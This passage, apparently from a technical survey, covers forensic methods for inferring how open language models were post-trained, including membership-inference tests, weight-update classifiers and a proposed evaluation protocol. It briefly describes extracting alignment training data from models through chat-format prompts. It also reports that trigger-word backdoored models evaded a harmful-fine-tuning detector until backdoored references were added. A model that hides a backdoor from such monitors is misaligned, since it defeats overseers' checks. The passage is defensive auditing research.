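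Chen and colleagues note that Sinha and colleagues didn't compare these differences with the spread between reruns. The ORPO result on Llama may also simply reflect damage to the model, since its average score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12.

Training data can also determine what an activation test finds. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how well models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Post-training made their answers worse on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change came during SFT. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples to the fine-tuning data, without changing the training method, improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

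## Models released with their reinforcement-learning prompts: what outputs reveal

The measures in the earlier sections all need a model's weights, but most frontier developers give the public access only to their models' outputs. Researchers who work from outputs have mostly studied whether a model's training included a particular prompt, which is a narrower question than how the developer trained the model. They call this task membership inference.

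When a model is released with its reinforcement-learning prompts, researchers know which prompts it was trained on. One example is Open-Reasoner-Zero, an RL-Zero model trained from a Qwen2.5 base with PPO. Ai2 also publishes the prompts for its OLMo models. A researcher can mix prompts from such a list (members) with other prompts (non-members) and count how often a test classifies them correctly.

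The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test ranks a random member as more suspicious than a random non-member. A test that gets 70 of 100 such pairs right has an AUC of 0.70, and guessing gives 0.50.

If reinforcement learning affected a model's outputs on its training prompts in a way that SFT doesn't, detecting a trained prompt would also reveal the training method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, explain why the effects might differ. SFT repeatedly raises the probability of one fixed answer, so a tester can look for text to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. Because RLVR doesn't train the model on a fixed answer, a tester has to examine the model's own answers to a prompt as a group.

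### Min-kNN Distance

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B base with GRPO and with DAPO, making about six passes over the data. As training went on, the model's answers to the same training prompt grew more alike in wording, logic and meaning. Their test, Min-kNN Distance, measures this convergence from text alone.

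The tester samples 32 answers to a prompt and computes the edit distance between every two of them. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "x = 12" into "x = 17" takes one substitution in six characters, so the distance is about 0.17. The tester then finds each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the k smallest of these:

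Min-kNN = (NN₁ + NN₂ + … + NNₖ) / k

where NN₁ is the smallest nearest-neighbour distance, NN₂ the next smallest, and so on. Zhang and colleagues set k to 10. A low score suggests a trained prompt.

Suppose a model gives four answers, A to D, and k is 2. The distances are 0.10 for A–B, 0.60 for A–C, 0.70 for A–D, 0.50 for B–C, 0.65 for B–D and 0.40 for C–D. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.10 for A and B and 0.40 for C and D, so the score is 0.10. If the closest two answers to another prompt were 0.45 apart, its score would be 0.45, and a cut-off of 0.3 would flag only the first prompt.

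The test uses only the smallest distances because training doesn't reduce the answers to a single solution. Zhang and colleagues found two to four clusters of similar reasoning for most training prompts. Answers from different clusters can be far apart even when each closely matches another answer in its own cluster.

### Self-Critique and RL-MIA

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for the same kind of narrowing in the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model answer a prompt and then write a second response that critiques the first. If the entropy follows nearly the same course in both, the model may have settled on one narrow path during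 training. The score is

cosine(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter response / length of the longer)

where E₁ and E₂ list the entropy at each token, with zeros added to the shorter list. Entropies of (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 1 after padding, and the length ratio lowers the score to 0.75. Computing entropy takes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which closed services rarely provide.

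Tao and colleagues also built a benchmark, RL-MIA, by adding test problems to a model's reinforcement-learning data. The two versions that Zhang and colleagues reused mix 50 test puzzles with 950 others (K&K) or 450 others (SAT), and each appears three times in training. The detector must then identify the 50 test puzzles in a set of 100. Tao and colleagues report that Self-Critique raised the AUC by up to 30% over other methods, which performed close to chance.

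### How well the two tests did

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests and five older methods on eight models. One of the older methods was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the model's probabilities.

| Model | Min-kNN | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
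| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, K&K | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K&K | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SAT | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Self-Critique did no better than guessing on average, even on the puzzles from its own benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained those four models themselves, so training differences may explain part of the gap from the original results. On Nvidia's ProRL model, Self-Critique scored 0.75 on the mathematics prompts and 0.47 on the code prompts. Min-kNN also did worse on code, scoring 0.80 on mathematics and 0.69 on code. Min-kNN's lowest score in the table, 0.57, could be due to chance if the 100 puzzles were half members and half non-members.

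The results for the four public models at the top of the table have a more serious problem. The members were 300 prompts from each model's training data, but the 300 non-members came from five other sets of mathematics problems, many of them hard competition problems. A model's answers to hard problems probably vary more whether or not it has trained on them. Rewording the training prompts barely changed the AUC for DAPO-Qwen-32B (0.71 against 0.72). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but rewording would not remove a difference in difficulty. Running Min-kNN on the anchor, before any reinforcement learning, would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of training. If Qwen2.5-7B base also gave an AUC near 0.75 on Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompts, the test would be picking up differences between the problem sets rather than the effects of training.

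Detection improves somewhat when the auditor also has the model's checkpoint from before RLVR. Liu and colleagues compare how often the two versions solve a prompt and how much their answers differ, which gives an AUC of around 0.8 on mathematics. The method works poorly on prompts that the earlier checkpoint already solved reliably, because RLVR had little left to change there. Liu and colleagues also assume the auditor knows that the developer used RLVR, which training forensics would have to establish.

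### Matched prompts and realistic training

*WildTrace* tests twelve detection methods on members and non-members drawn from the same data. The researchers trained each of three OLMo 3 7B checkpoints for one further stage: SFT on 2.15 million examples from the base, DPO on 260,000 pairs from Ai2's SFT model, and GRPO on 170,000 prompts from Ai2's DPO model. For each stage, they held out 250 examples from each of four tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following and question answering) and compared them with 250 used in training. Classifiers given only the text could hardly separate the two groups.

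The table averages the four tasks. Min-K%++, the best method overall, scores a text by the tokens that the model found least likely.

| Method | SFT model | DPO model | GRPO model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.491 | 0.529 |
| Perplexity | 0.540 | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.514 |
| Min-kNN | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Self-Critique | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.504 |

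Neither of the tests designed for reinforcement learning could identify the GRPO prompts. Min-kNN's best result was 0.571 on mathematics, where text-only classifiers reached 0.55. The choice of member prompts can't explain the failure, because the researchers picked only prompts for which some answers had earned a nonzero advantage, so the model had learned something from each one.

Part of the drop from Zhang and colleagues' results probably comes from matching the prompts. *WildTrace* shows that when prompts are unmatched, a difference in subject can be mistaken for evidence of training. Among sets the model had never trained on, perplexity separated code from question answering with an AUC of 0.908, and code from mathematics with an AUC of 0.63.

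Repetition probably accounts for some of the rest. The GRPO run lasted 450 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts prompts, the run covered at most 28,800 and is unlikely to have repeated any, whereas RL-MIA repeats each test puzzle three times. The amount of other data also matters. In *WildTrace*'s smaller SFT runs, a method related to Min-K%++ had an average AUC of 0.80 with 10,000 training examples and 0.50 with 100,000.

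Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used random assignment to measure how much a single exposure to a midtraining document, rather than a reinforcement-learning prompt, changes a model. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B in Ai2's data order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Ai2's released run, which used the same seed, shows how the model would have turned out without the inserted documents.

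Training on a new document once made the model assign it a slightly higher probability, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much that they could rarely be used to identify a particular document. With Ai2's run as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, and a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members correctly flagged only 3.8% of members. A real auditor wouldn't have that run, and the AUC was 0.603 with the checkpoint from before midtraining as the reference. Without any reference, the best method reached 0.566.

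Repeated exposure made papers much easier to detect. At the same 1% error rate, with about 100 pairs at each exposure level, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers seen once, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. Developers often reuse reinforcement-learning prompts, so detectors might do better on a long training run that repeats a small set of prompts than *WildTrace* suggests.

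Pooling also helped. With the near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection of documents, at the 5% significance level. An auditor could pool reinforcement-learning prompts in the same way, but Min-kNN's average AUC of 0.508 is barely above chance, so there is almost no signal to combine.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through Ai2's SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and 89% of the average effect remained. An effect found in a finished model may therefore come from text it was trained on long before post-training. This matters for OLMo 3, whose midtraining included instruction data and reasoning traces.

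### Getting the training data back out

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got models to output their own training data without starting from known prompts. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that starts the user's turn, and the model generated a user message. Because that marker had been used in post-training, the continuations tended to resemble post-training examples.

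Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples and searched Ai2's published SFT data for the closest match to each, using a model that scores similarity of meaning. They estimate that matching characters instead would undercount the extracted data at least tenfold. For example, one sample repeated a training question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 with different wrong options, and scored 0.986 on meaning but 0.699 on characters.

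The method also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero. When prompted with the opening of its chat format, the 7B model wrote a question, reasoning and an answer, and some of the questions matched training prompts word for word. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because PPO rewards the answers and doesn't directly train the model to produce the questions. They also found that many training prompts were more probable under this model than under the Qwen base model, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

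That rise doesn't yet show that the model memorized particular prompts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might make all such questions more probable. Testing this would take similar questions left out of the reinforcement learning, but the comparison covers only prompts from the training set. Banaei and colleagues saw this kind of shift in midtraining, where the probability of arXiv papers outside the training data rose by more than the amount a paper gained from being included. Some of the questions may also have been in the base model's pretraining data.

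Extraction could still help identify the post-training method. An SFT example includes a full answer, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's training data has only a question and a final result. If an analyst recovers long answers that match a known data set, they more likely came from SFT. Finding no match is harder to interpret, because the developer may have run SFT on unpublished answers. This attack doesn't directly apply to closed models, because the provider controls the chat format.

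### Outputs at each stage of OLMo 2

Researchers can also compare a model's outputs on one task after each training stage, without using the training prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on their recall task, in which the model must name the task listed beside one entity.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
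| DPO | 49 |
| RLVR | 48 |

SFT removed most of the failures, and RLVR changed the total by one. Even the drop from 58 to 49 could be chance if the trials were independent. An analyst with only these outputs could distinguish the base model from the other three but couldn't tell whether the developer had stopped after SFT.

The later stages may have had little effect on this task, although both raised the 1B model's score on grade-school mathematics, as the section on OLMo 2 described. An output test therefore needs tasks close to the ones a developer trained on, which an outsider usually has to guess. Even then, a higher mathematics score could come from SFT on worked solutions.

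### Does a trained prompt imply reinforcement learning?

Detecting a trained prompt would show that a developer used reinforcement learning only if SFT on the same prompts gave a different result, and one experiment suggests that it might not. Zhang and colleagues ran Min-kNN on OpenR1-Distill-7B, a student model trained by SFT on the answers of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. The AUC on its SFT prompts was 0.76, as high as for any of the four public reinforcement-learning models. The researchers suggest that the student inherited the teacher's narrow range of answers. The non-members again came from a separate set of problems, so difficulty may have inflated this score as well. But if the result holds, the test can flag a model that never went through reinforcement learning.

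Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *WildTrace* trained copies of one model on the same prompts with both SFT and RLVR. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces of both methods. SFT improved the model's prediction of correct solutions more for problems it had trained on than for others, and the gap grew with more passes over the data. RLVR could change the model's behaviour on trained problems without making tests based on text probability any better at identifying those problems. A strong trace in the probabilities is therefore some evidence for SFT or pretraining over RLVR. A weak trace is consistent with RLVR, but also with a single pass of SFT over a large data set, as *WildTrace*'s scores show.

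The narrowing of answers may be more useful to an analyst who isn't looking for particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues counted fragments of reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200 of their GRPO run, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on prompts the model hadn't trained on. Most of the increase was therefore general, and an analyst could look for it without knowing the training data. They would still need an earlier checkpoint for comparison, and results from the distilled student suggest that SFT can pass the same narrowing on to another model.

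One could test whether Min-kNN responds to reinforcement learning or to any training on a narrow set of answers by training two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on the first copy's correct answers, and then running Min-kNN on both. The comparison would need matched non-members and equal numbers of passes over the prompts. OLMo 3's public data and code make the experiment possible. For now, a positive result from these detectors is at most evidence that a developer trained on a prompt or something close to it. A negative result is very weak evidence that the developer did not, since the GRPO model in *WildTrace* had certainly gone through reinforcement learning and Min-kNN barely beat chance on its prompts.

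## Building and testing a classifier on these releases

Tests on outputs barely reveal which prompts a model was trained on, so a classifier of training methods has to start from weights and, where possible, an anchor. It would take a labelled pair, measure the update (such as its size or the share of weights it left unchanged) and return "SFT", "DPO" or "reinforcement learning". Such a program is easy to write but much harder to test, because the released models provide few independent cases and differ in more than the training method.

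### The cases side by side

The table adds Apertus 1.5, an open 8B model from a Swiss project, to the families in the earlier sections. According to Laubrock, its developers released checkpoints after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order.

| Family | Anchor known | Methods | Order of stages | Number format | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B to 405B | yes, less certain at 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR | bf16 mixed precision in SFT and DPO | none, but two RLVR branches at 8B |
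| OLMo 3, 7B | yes, one DPO anchor uncertain | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR; only RLVR in RL-Zero | compared as bf16 | none |
| OLMo 2, 1B | yes, but not the default base | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR | anchor 32-bit, later files 16-bit | two outside repeats of DPO |
| Pythia | yes | pretraining, SFT, PPO | SFT, PPO | a mix of fp16, 32-bit and bf16 | four seeds per post-training stage |
| Qwen base and instruct | base only | several per pair | varies with size | compared as bf16 | none |
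| Models others trained from Qwen | yes | SFT, RLVR | one stage per pair | compared as bf16 | none |
| Qwen3-1.7B reruns | yes, though possibly already post-trained | SFT, DPO, GRPO | each from the same start | activations compared instead | up to 20 (SFT) |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | yes | SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment | in that order | still to check | none known |

No family has everything a classifier needs. Tülu 3 and OLMo have all three methods but almost no reruns, while Pythia has reruns but no released DPO stage. The Qwen3-1.7B runs include all three methods and reruns, but the main SFT and DPO runs trained adapters, while the GRPO runs trained all the weights. A classifier could therefore identify GRPO from the larger number of changed matrices alone.

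*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation between models, collected seven released lineages, each with a base model, an SFT model and a model from a later stage: OLMo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. According to their developers, four of these end in DPO, two in RLHF and one, DeepSeekMath, in GRPO. Holding out DeepSeekMath for testing would leave a classifier no GRPO example to train on, so RLHF and GRPO would have to share one label, with three examples.

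### A threshold that sorts fifteen pairs

The simplest classifier is a single threshold on the share of weights that post-training leaves unchanged. In the fifteen Qwen pairs that Zhu and colleagues measured, SFT left at most 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left at least 36.3%. Labelling pairs below 25% as SFT and pairs above it as reinforcement learning classifies all fifteen correctly.

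The next table applies the same rule to other updates from the earlier sections.

| Update | True method | Weights unchanged | Label from the 25% rule | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think SFT | SFT | 1% | SFT | yes |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero, five runs | reinforcement learning | 53 to 72% | reinforcement learning | yes |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | DPO | 76% | reinforcement learning | no |
| OLMo 3 Think DPO | DPO | 79% | reinforcement learning | no |
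| Zephyr DPO | DPO | 26% | reinforcement learning | no |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B SFT, weights kept in bf16, three learning rates | SFT | 99%, 90%, 36% | reinforcement learning | no, all three |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B GRPO, 32-bit weights | reinforcement learning | 0% | SFT | no |
| OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | pretraining | 0% | SFT | no |

The perfect score did not reveal these errors because the fifteen pairs include no DPO, no pretraining and no SFT with weights kept in bf16. Twelve of the fifteen are reinforcement learning, so a program that always answered "reinforcement learning" would score 80%.

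One could defend the rule on the Tülu DPO stage, since Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning. The three DPO rows are then correct, but an inspector can no longer tell from the label whether the model trained on its own answers. The SFT rows are wrong under either definition.

Moving the cut doesn't help, because a cut high enough to classify the SFT run at 99% correctly would lie above every reinforcement-learning run in the table. Whether a fixed cut works also depends on the length of training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed PPO training in two models with 1 and 4 billion weights and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. A long enough run might therefore fall below any cut, as the low ProRL values already suggested.

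The same paper reports that in 7B models, SFT also substantially changed the output head, the last matrix, which turns activations into scores for each token, while RLVR did not. A classifier could use this as another feature by measuring the head separately from the other layers. As with overall sparsity, it is unclear whether the difference comes from the method or only from SFT's higher learning rate.

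### Published classifiers that read weights

No published classifier of post-training method appears to have been tested for accuracy on model families outside its training data. A related field, weight space learning, uses trained networks as data for other networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three main uses for learned summaries of weights: predicting a model's behaviour, finding models in a collection and editing them.

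*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the closest attempt at identifying the method. LoRA is the most common kind of adapter and represents each update as the product of two thin matrices. Paul assembled 38 LoRA adapters for one Llama chat model with 3 billion weights. Ten came from SFT on preferred replies and 14 from DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful replies. Paul made another ten without training, by computing a "steering" direction from the model's activations and writing it directly into an adapter. The last four came from an earlier experiment.

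The classifier was a logistic regression on properties of each layer's update, such as its size, stable rank and strongest directions. It separated SFT from each DPO group with an AUC of 1.00. However, the SFT adapters were trained on good replies and the DPO adapters on reversed preferences, so they differed in data and goal as well as method. The largest SFT comparison also had only 11 test adapters, all for the same base model.

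A smaller comparison in the paper shows that such scores can depend on very few examples. Paul reports that, on five test adapters, one type of matrix distinguished the two kinds of DPO data with an AUC of 0.83 and another with an AUC of 0.50. If the adapters were split three to two, they form six pairs with one adapter of each kind, and the higher AUC reflects only two more correctly ranked pairs.

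The steering adapters gave the most useful result. Paul trained the classifier to separate SFT adapters from DPO adapters, with DPO labelled "drifted", then tested it on the steering adapters. It rated every steering adapter as less drifted than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The classifier got the order exactly backwards instead of treating the unfamiliar method as uncertain, and Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each method.

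Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ran into the same problem with a different design. Their method, TRACE, measures how far SFT trained a model to comply with harmful requests. For each base model, they first train reference models on purely harmful, safety or ordinary data. They average the harmful updates into one reference and the other two kinds into another, then find the mixture of the two that best matches an unknown update:

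score = harmful coefficient / (harmful coefficient + harmless coefficient)

If the best mixture uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25.

Across models trained with 19 different proportions of harmful data, the rank correlation between the score and the true proportion was 0.986 to 0.992 in four model families. A matched test compared two models trained on identical prompts that differed only in whether the target answers complied or refused. The average AUC was 0.988, so the score doesn't simply detect exposure to harmful prompts.

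But when Bao and colleagues tested backdoored models, which behave badly only after a trigger word, the AUC was 0.232, well below chance. Adding backdoored models to the references raised it to 0.721. They also tested spectral features based on Paul's on their own task of separating harmful from harmless SFT, where the average AUCs were between 0.63 and 0.68. That task differs from distinguishing SFT from DPO, but the result suggests that a perfect score on one set of adapters may not hold elsewhere.

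TRACE succeeds on four families because it builds new references for each one. Using four to eight reference models per type of data gave results close to those from the full set of 16. An auditor could try the same approach with SFT, DPO and GRPO references trained from a suspect model's anchor, but Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work. If the references for each method came from only one data set, the comparison might identify the data rather than the method, since Altaf found more overlap between updates when the runs used the same kind of text.

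*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question. It represents a model as a graph, with units as nodes and weights on the edges, and a second network takes this graph as input. Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its behaviour, and the graph form makes the second network ignore any such reordering.

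One study trained 4,000 tiny models with 3 to 5 million weights on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. Without an anchor, the best classifier identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy, while a plain network that read the weights as one long list got 50%. In a second task, a variant that marked which weights had changed scored a macro-F1 of 0.952 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). Such a tool would be useful to an analyst who has only a finished model. However, the study tested only one fine-tuning method, and the released families contain a few dozen labelled stages, far fewer than the thousands of models used here.

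*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what mixture of data a model was fine-tuned on. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 steps. At each step, it measures how strongly sample texts from each candidate category would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and a small network converts these measurements into proportions. The average error per category was 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. One could adapt the idea by comparing a model's weight update with the directions in which an SFT loss, a DPO loss and a reinforcement-learning reward would push the weights. The adapted method would have to handle pipelines with several stages, which WARP's tests don't include.

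### The held-out family test

In a held-out family test, the researcher removes one family, builds the classifier on the others, including choosing the features and setting the thresholds, and then classifies the removed family once. The researcher repeats this for every family and adds up the errors.

An ordinary random split makes the test much easier. It might put Tülu 3's 8B DPO checkpoint in the training set and its 70B DPO checkpoint in the test set. A classifier could then label the 70B checkpoint correctly by recognizing Tülu's recipe, without having learned anything about DPO in general.

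*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) measured how large this gap can be on a related question. Rane trained 36 adapters for one small Qwen model, using 18 data sets from five subject areas and two seeds per data set. A classifier trained on the weights of adapters from one seed identified the data sets of adapters from the other seed 100% of the time. When the classifier had to name the subject area of a data set it had never seen, its accuracy was 42% from weights, 61% from activations and 64% from generated text, against 20% for guessing. A pilot had also scored 100%, but a control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier had only been recognizing data sets.

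The fifteen Qwen pairs allow a small version of the test. One possible rule puts the cut halfway between the highest SFT value and the lowest reinforcement-learning value in the training data. With all fifteen pairs, the cut falls at 27.6% and there are no errors. Without the six pairs whose models have 1.5 billion weights, the highest SFT value is 18.8% and the lowest reinforcement-learning value is 61.7%, so the cut moves to about 40%. This cut misclassifies the two ProRL models, at 38.4% and 36.3%, as SFT.

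Removing each of the other sizes in turn produces no further errors, although the 14B SFT model passes by less than a percentage point. The score drops from 15 out of 15 to 13 out of 15, and every model still descends from Qwen.

Models can belong to the same family because they share a base model or a post-training recipe. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 have different base models, but Ai2 designed both recipes and used the same length-normalized DPO loss in each. Nemotron-Cascade comes from Nvidia but starts from a Qwen3 base. A strict test would remove from the training set every model that shares either the base or the recipe of the model under test. This leaves fewer families to train on, but it matches the situation an inspector would probably face, where both the base and the recipe are new.

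### Why 21 checkpoints can count as seven

Suppose a classifier is tested on the seven lineages in *COOPSHIFT* and makes no mistakes. The true error rate could still be well above zero. The usual upper bound is the error rate p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of independent cases.

| Independent cases, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
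|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 13% bound requires 21 independent examples, but the 21 checkpoints provide only 14 labelled pairs, because each lineage of three checkpoints has two updates. Those pairs aren't independent either, since both updates in a lineage usually share a base, a laboratory and some data. If the classifier gets one right because of a quirk of the lineage, it will probably get the other right too.

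A common correction for lineages with three cases each is

effective cases = 21 / (1 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between errors within a lineage. With r = 0 there are 21 effective cases, with r = 0.5 there are 10.5, and with r = 1 there are seven. A perfect score gives no way of estimating r, because there are no errors to correlate. The cautious choice is seven, with a bound of 35%. Liu and colleagues likewise let each lineage contribute one estimate to their averages, and Laubrock bases the summary statistics on model families.

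This correction can change a conclusion. When Rane treated all 36 predictions as independent, the 95% interval for accuracy when predicting from weights was 25 to 58%, which excludes the 20% expected from guessing. Resampling whole data sets widened the interval to 19 to 64%, which includes 20%.

Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 independent families without an error. Repeated runs within a family help measure the rerun band, but they can't replace new families.

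### Stage order as a shortcut

SFT comes first, DPO second and RLVR last in Tülu 3's three sizes, OLMo 2's four sizes and the Think and Instruct routes of OLMo 3 7B. A rule based only on a pair's position in this sequence would correctly label all 27 pairs from these models without using their weights.

A classifier that does use the weights could learn the same rule by accident. Tülu 3's peak learning rate fell with each stage at 8B and 70B, so later updates tend to be smaller. The anchor also changes from stage to stage, and leverage depends on it.

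The position rule fails on other releases. It mislabels all five RL-Zero runs because reinforcement learning is their first stage. In Apertus 1.5, it labels SFT correctly but swaps the labels of the next two stages. Controlled runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) fill another gap by applying DPO to both the Llama 3.1 8B base model and an SFT version of it. The next table shows where each method appears.

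| Method | Directly from the base | After SFT | After SFT and another stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Tülu 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 Think, Pythia | OLMo 3 Instruct | none |
| DPO | *Rewriting or Reweighting?* | Tülu 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Zephyr | Apertus 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | OLMo 3 RL-Zero | Apertus 1.5, Pythia PPO, DeepSeekMath | Tülu 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |

Comparisons along a row show the effect of position, and those down a column show the effect of the method, as long as little else changes, but usually a lot does. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, all the DPO runs use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so comparing them is a fair test of position. The SFT runs use 10⁻⁵, twenty times as high, so comparing them with the DPO runs again confounds method with learning rate.

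Apertus 1.5 would make an especially good test case because it has reinforcement learning before DPO and doesn't come from Ai2. None of the weight studies described so far includes it. If a classifier trained on Tülu and OLMo swapped the labels of those two stages, it would very likely have learned the order of the stages rather than the methods. The "final alignment" stage should not be scored until someone establishes which method it used.

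### A test protocol

The following procedure requires a suspect model's weights and at least one candidate anchor. Its thresholds would need tuning on the training families.

1. **Fix the labels before measuring anything.** Four are enough to start with: continued pretraining, SFT, preference optimization on fixed answers (DPO and its relatives), and reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. For hybrids such as rejection sampling, the only correct answer is "undetermined".

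2. **Check the anchor.** Compute the cosine between the suspect model and every available version of the base, then use the closest. Return "undetermined" if none is close, or if more than one kind of training may separate the two checkpoints.

3. **Put both files in the same number format.** If the changed weights stop at a sharp size limit, the sign of training in bf16 throughout, ignore the share of unchanged weights.

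4. **Measure several properties.** Record displacement, the share of unchanged weights, leverage on a fixed public text, and the change in each layer, with the output head listed separately.

5. **Train controls from the anchor.** Run all four kinds of training and stop each at the suspect update's displacement. With two data sets, two learning rates and four seeds for each kind, this takes 64 runs. Some may become unstable before they get that far. If every reinforcement-learning control does, that is evidence against reinforcement learning, though only for the recipes tried.

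6. **Return a label only if one method fits.** The suspect update should fall within the range of one method's controls and outside the ranges of the other three. If two methods fit, name both and mark the case as undetermined. If none fits, return "undetermined" as well, because Paul's steering adapters show what happens when a classifier has to choose between labels that don't apply.

7. **Freeze the procedure and run the held-out family test.** Train new controls from each held-out anchor, but leave the features and decision rules alone. Run two trivial classifiers on the same cases, one using only displacement and the other only stage position. A classifier that doesn't beat both hasn't shown that it detects the method.

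8. **Report how often it answered.** Give the share of families with a definite label, the errors among them, and the results for each method. If the procedure answers for five of seven families and gets all five right, the upper bound on its error rate is 45%, compared with 35% if it had answered for all seven correctly.

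## How far the calibration carries to frontier systems

The protocol above trains its controls from the suspect model's own anchor, because thresholds set on small public models may not hold for other models. Most labelled pairs in the earlier sections are of models with 8 billion weights or fewer, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. There is little evidence at that scale, and it covers reinforcement learning much better than SFT.

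### A labelled pair with 671 billion weights

DeepSeek published both V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and R1-Zero, which it trained from V3-Base using only GRPO, with no SFT stage. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

A very large model can therefore go through a long reinforcement-learning run with most of its stored weights unchanged. But one pair of checkpoints isn't enough to calibrate a test. The study includes no SFT or DPO stage from V3-Base for comparison, and the figures for Tülu 3's DPO stages at 8B and 70B are on either side of 86.0%, so 86.0% would fit DPO just as well. Without a second run, nobody knows how much the figure varies by chance. By the formula in the previous section, a classifier that labelled this one pair correctly could still have an error rate of up to 95%.

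The 86.0% figure for R1-Zero is also uncertain. Mukherjee and colleagues used their fixed tolerance of 0.00001, and R1-Zero is missing from their table of results at stricter tolerances. A stricter tolerance barely changed the figure for DeepSeekMath but cut Math-Shepherd's by 28 points, so R1-Zero's could fall a little or a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues state that all their models are in bf16, but a bf16 file may have been converted from a coarser format. If DeepSeek originally stored these weights in 8 bits, rounding could account for much of the 86.0%.

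R1-Zero also does not show that sparsity levels off in long runs, though Mukherjee and colleagues suggest it does. Training left less than half as many weights unchanged in Nvidia's first ProRL model as in R1-Zero, by a stricter count, but the two models also differ in size, training recipe and perhaps how their weights are stored.

DeepSeek's better-known R1 has a weaker label because DeepSeek trained it from the same base in several stages that alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. Subtracting V3-Base's weights from R1's gives the combined change from all those stages, and SFT probably accounts for most of it, as it does in the smaller releases. An analyst would need the checkpoints between the stages to label each one.

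### Weight changes sent between machines

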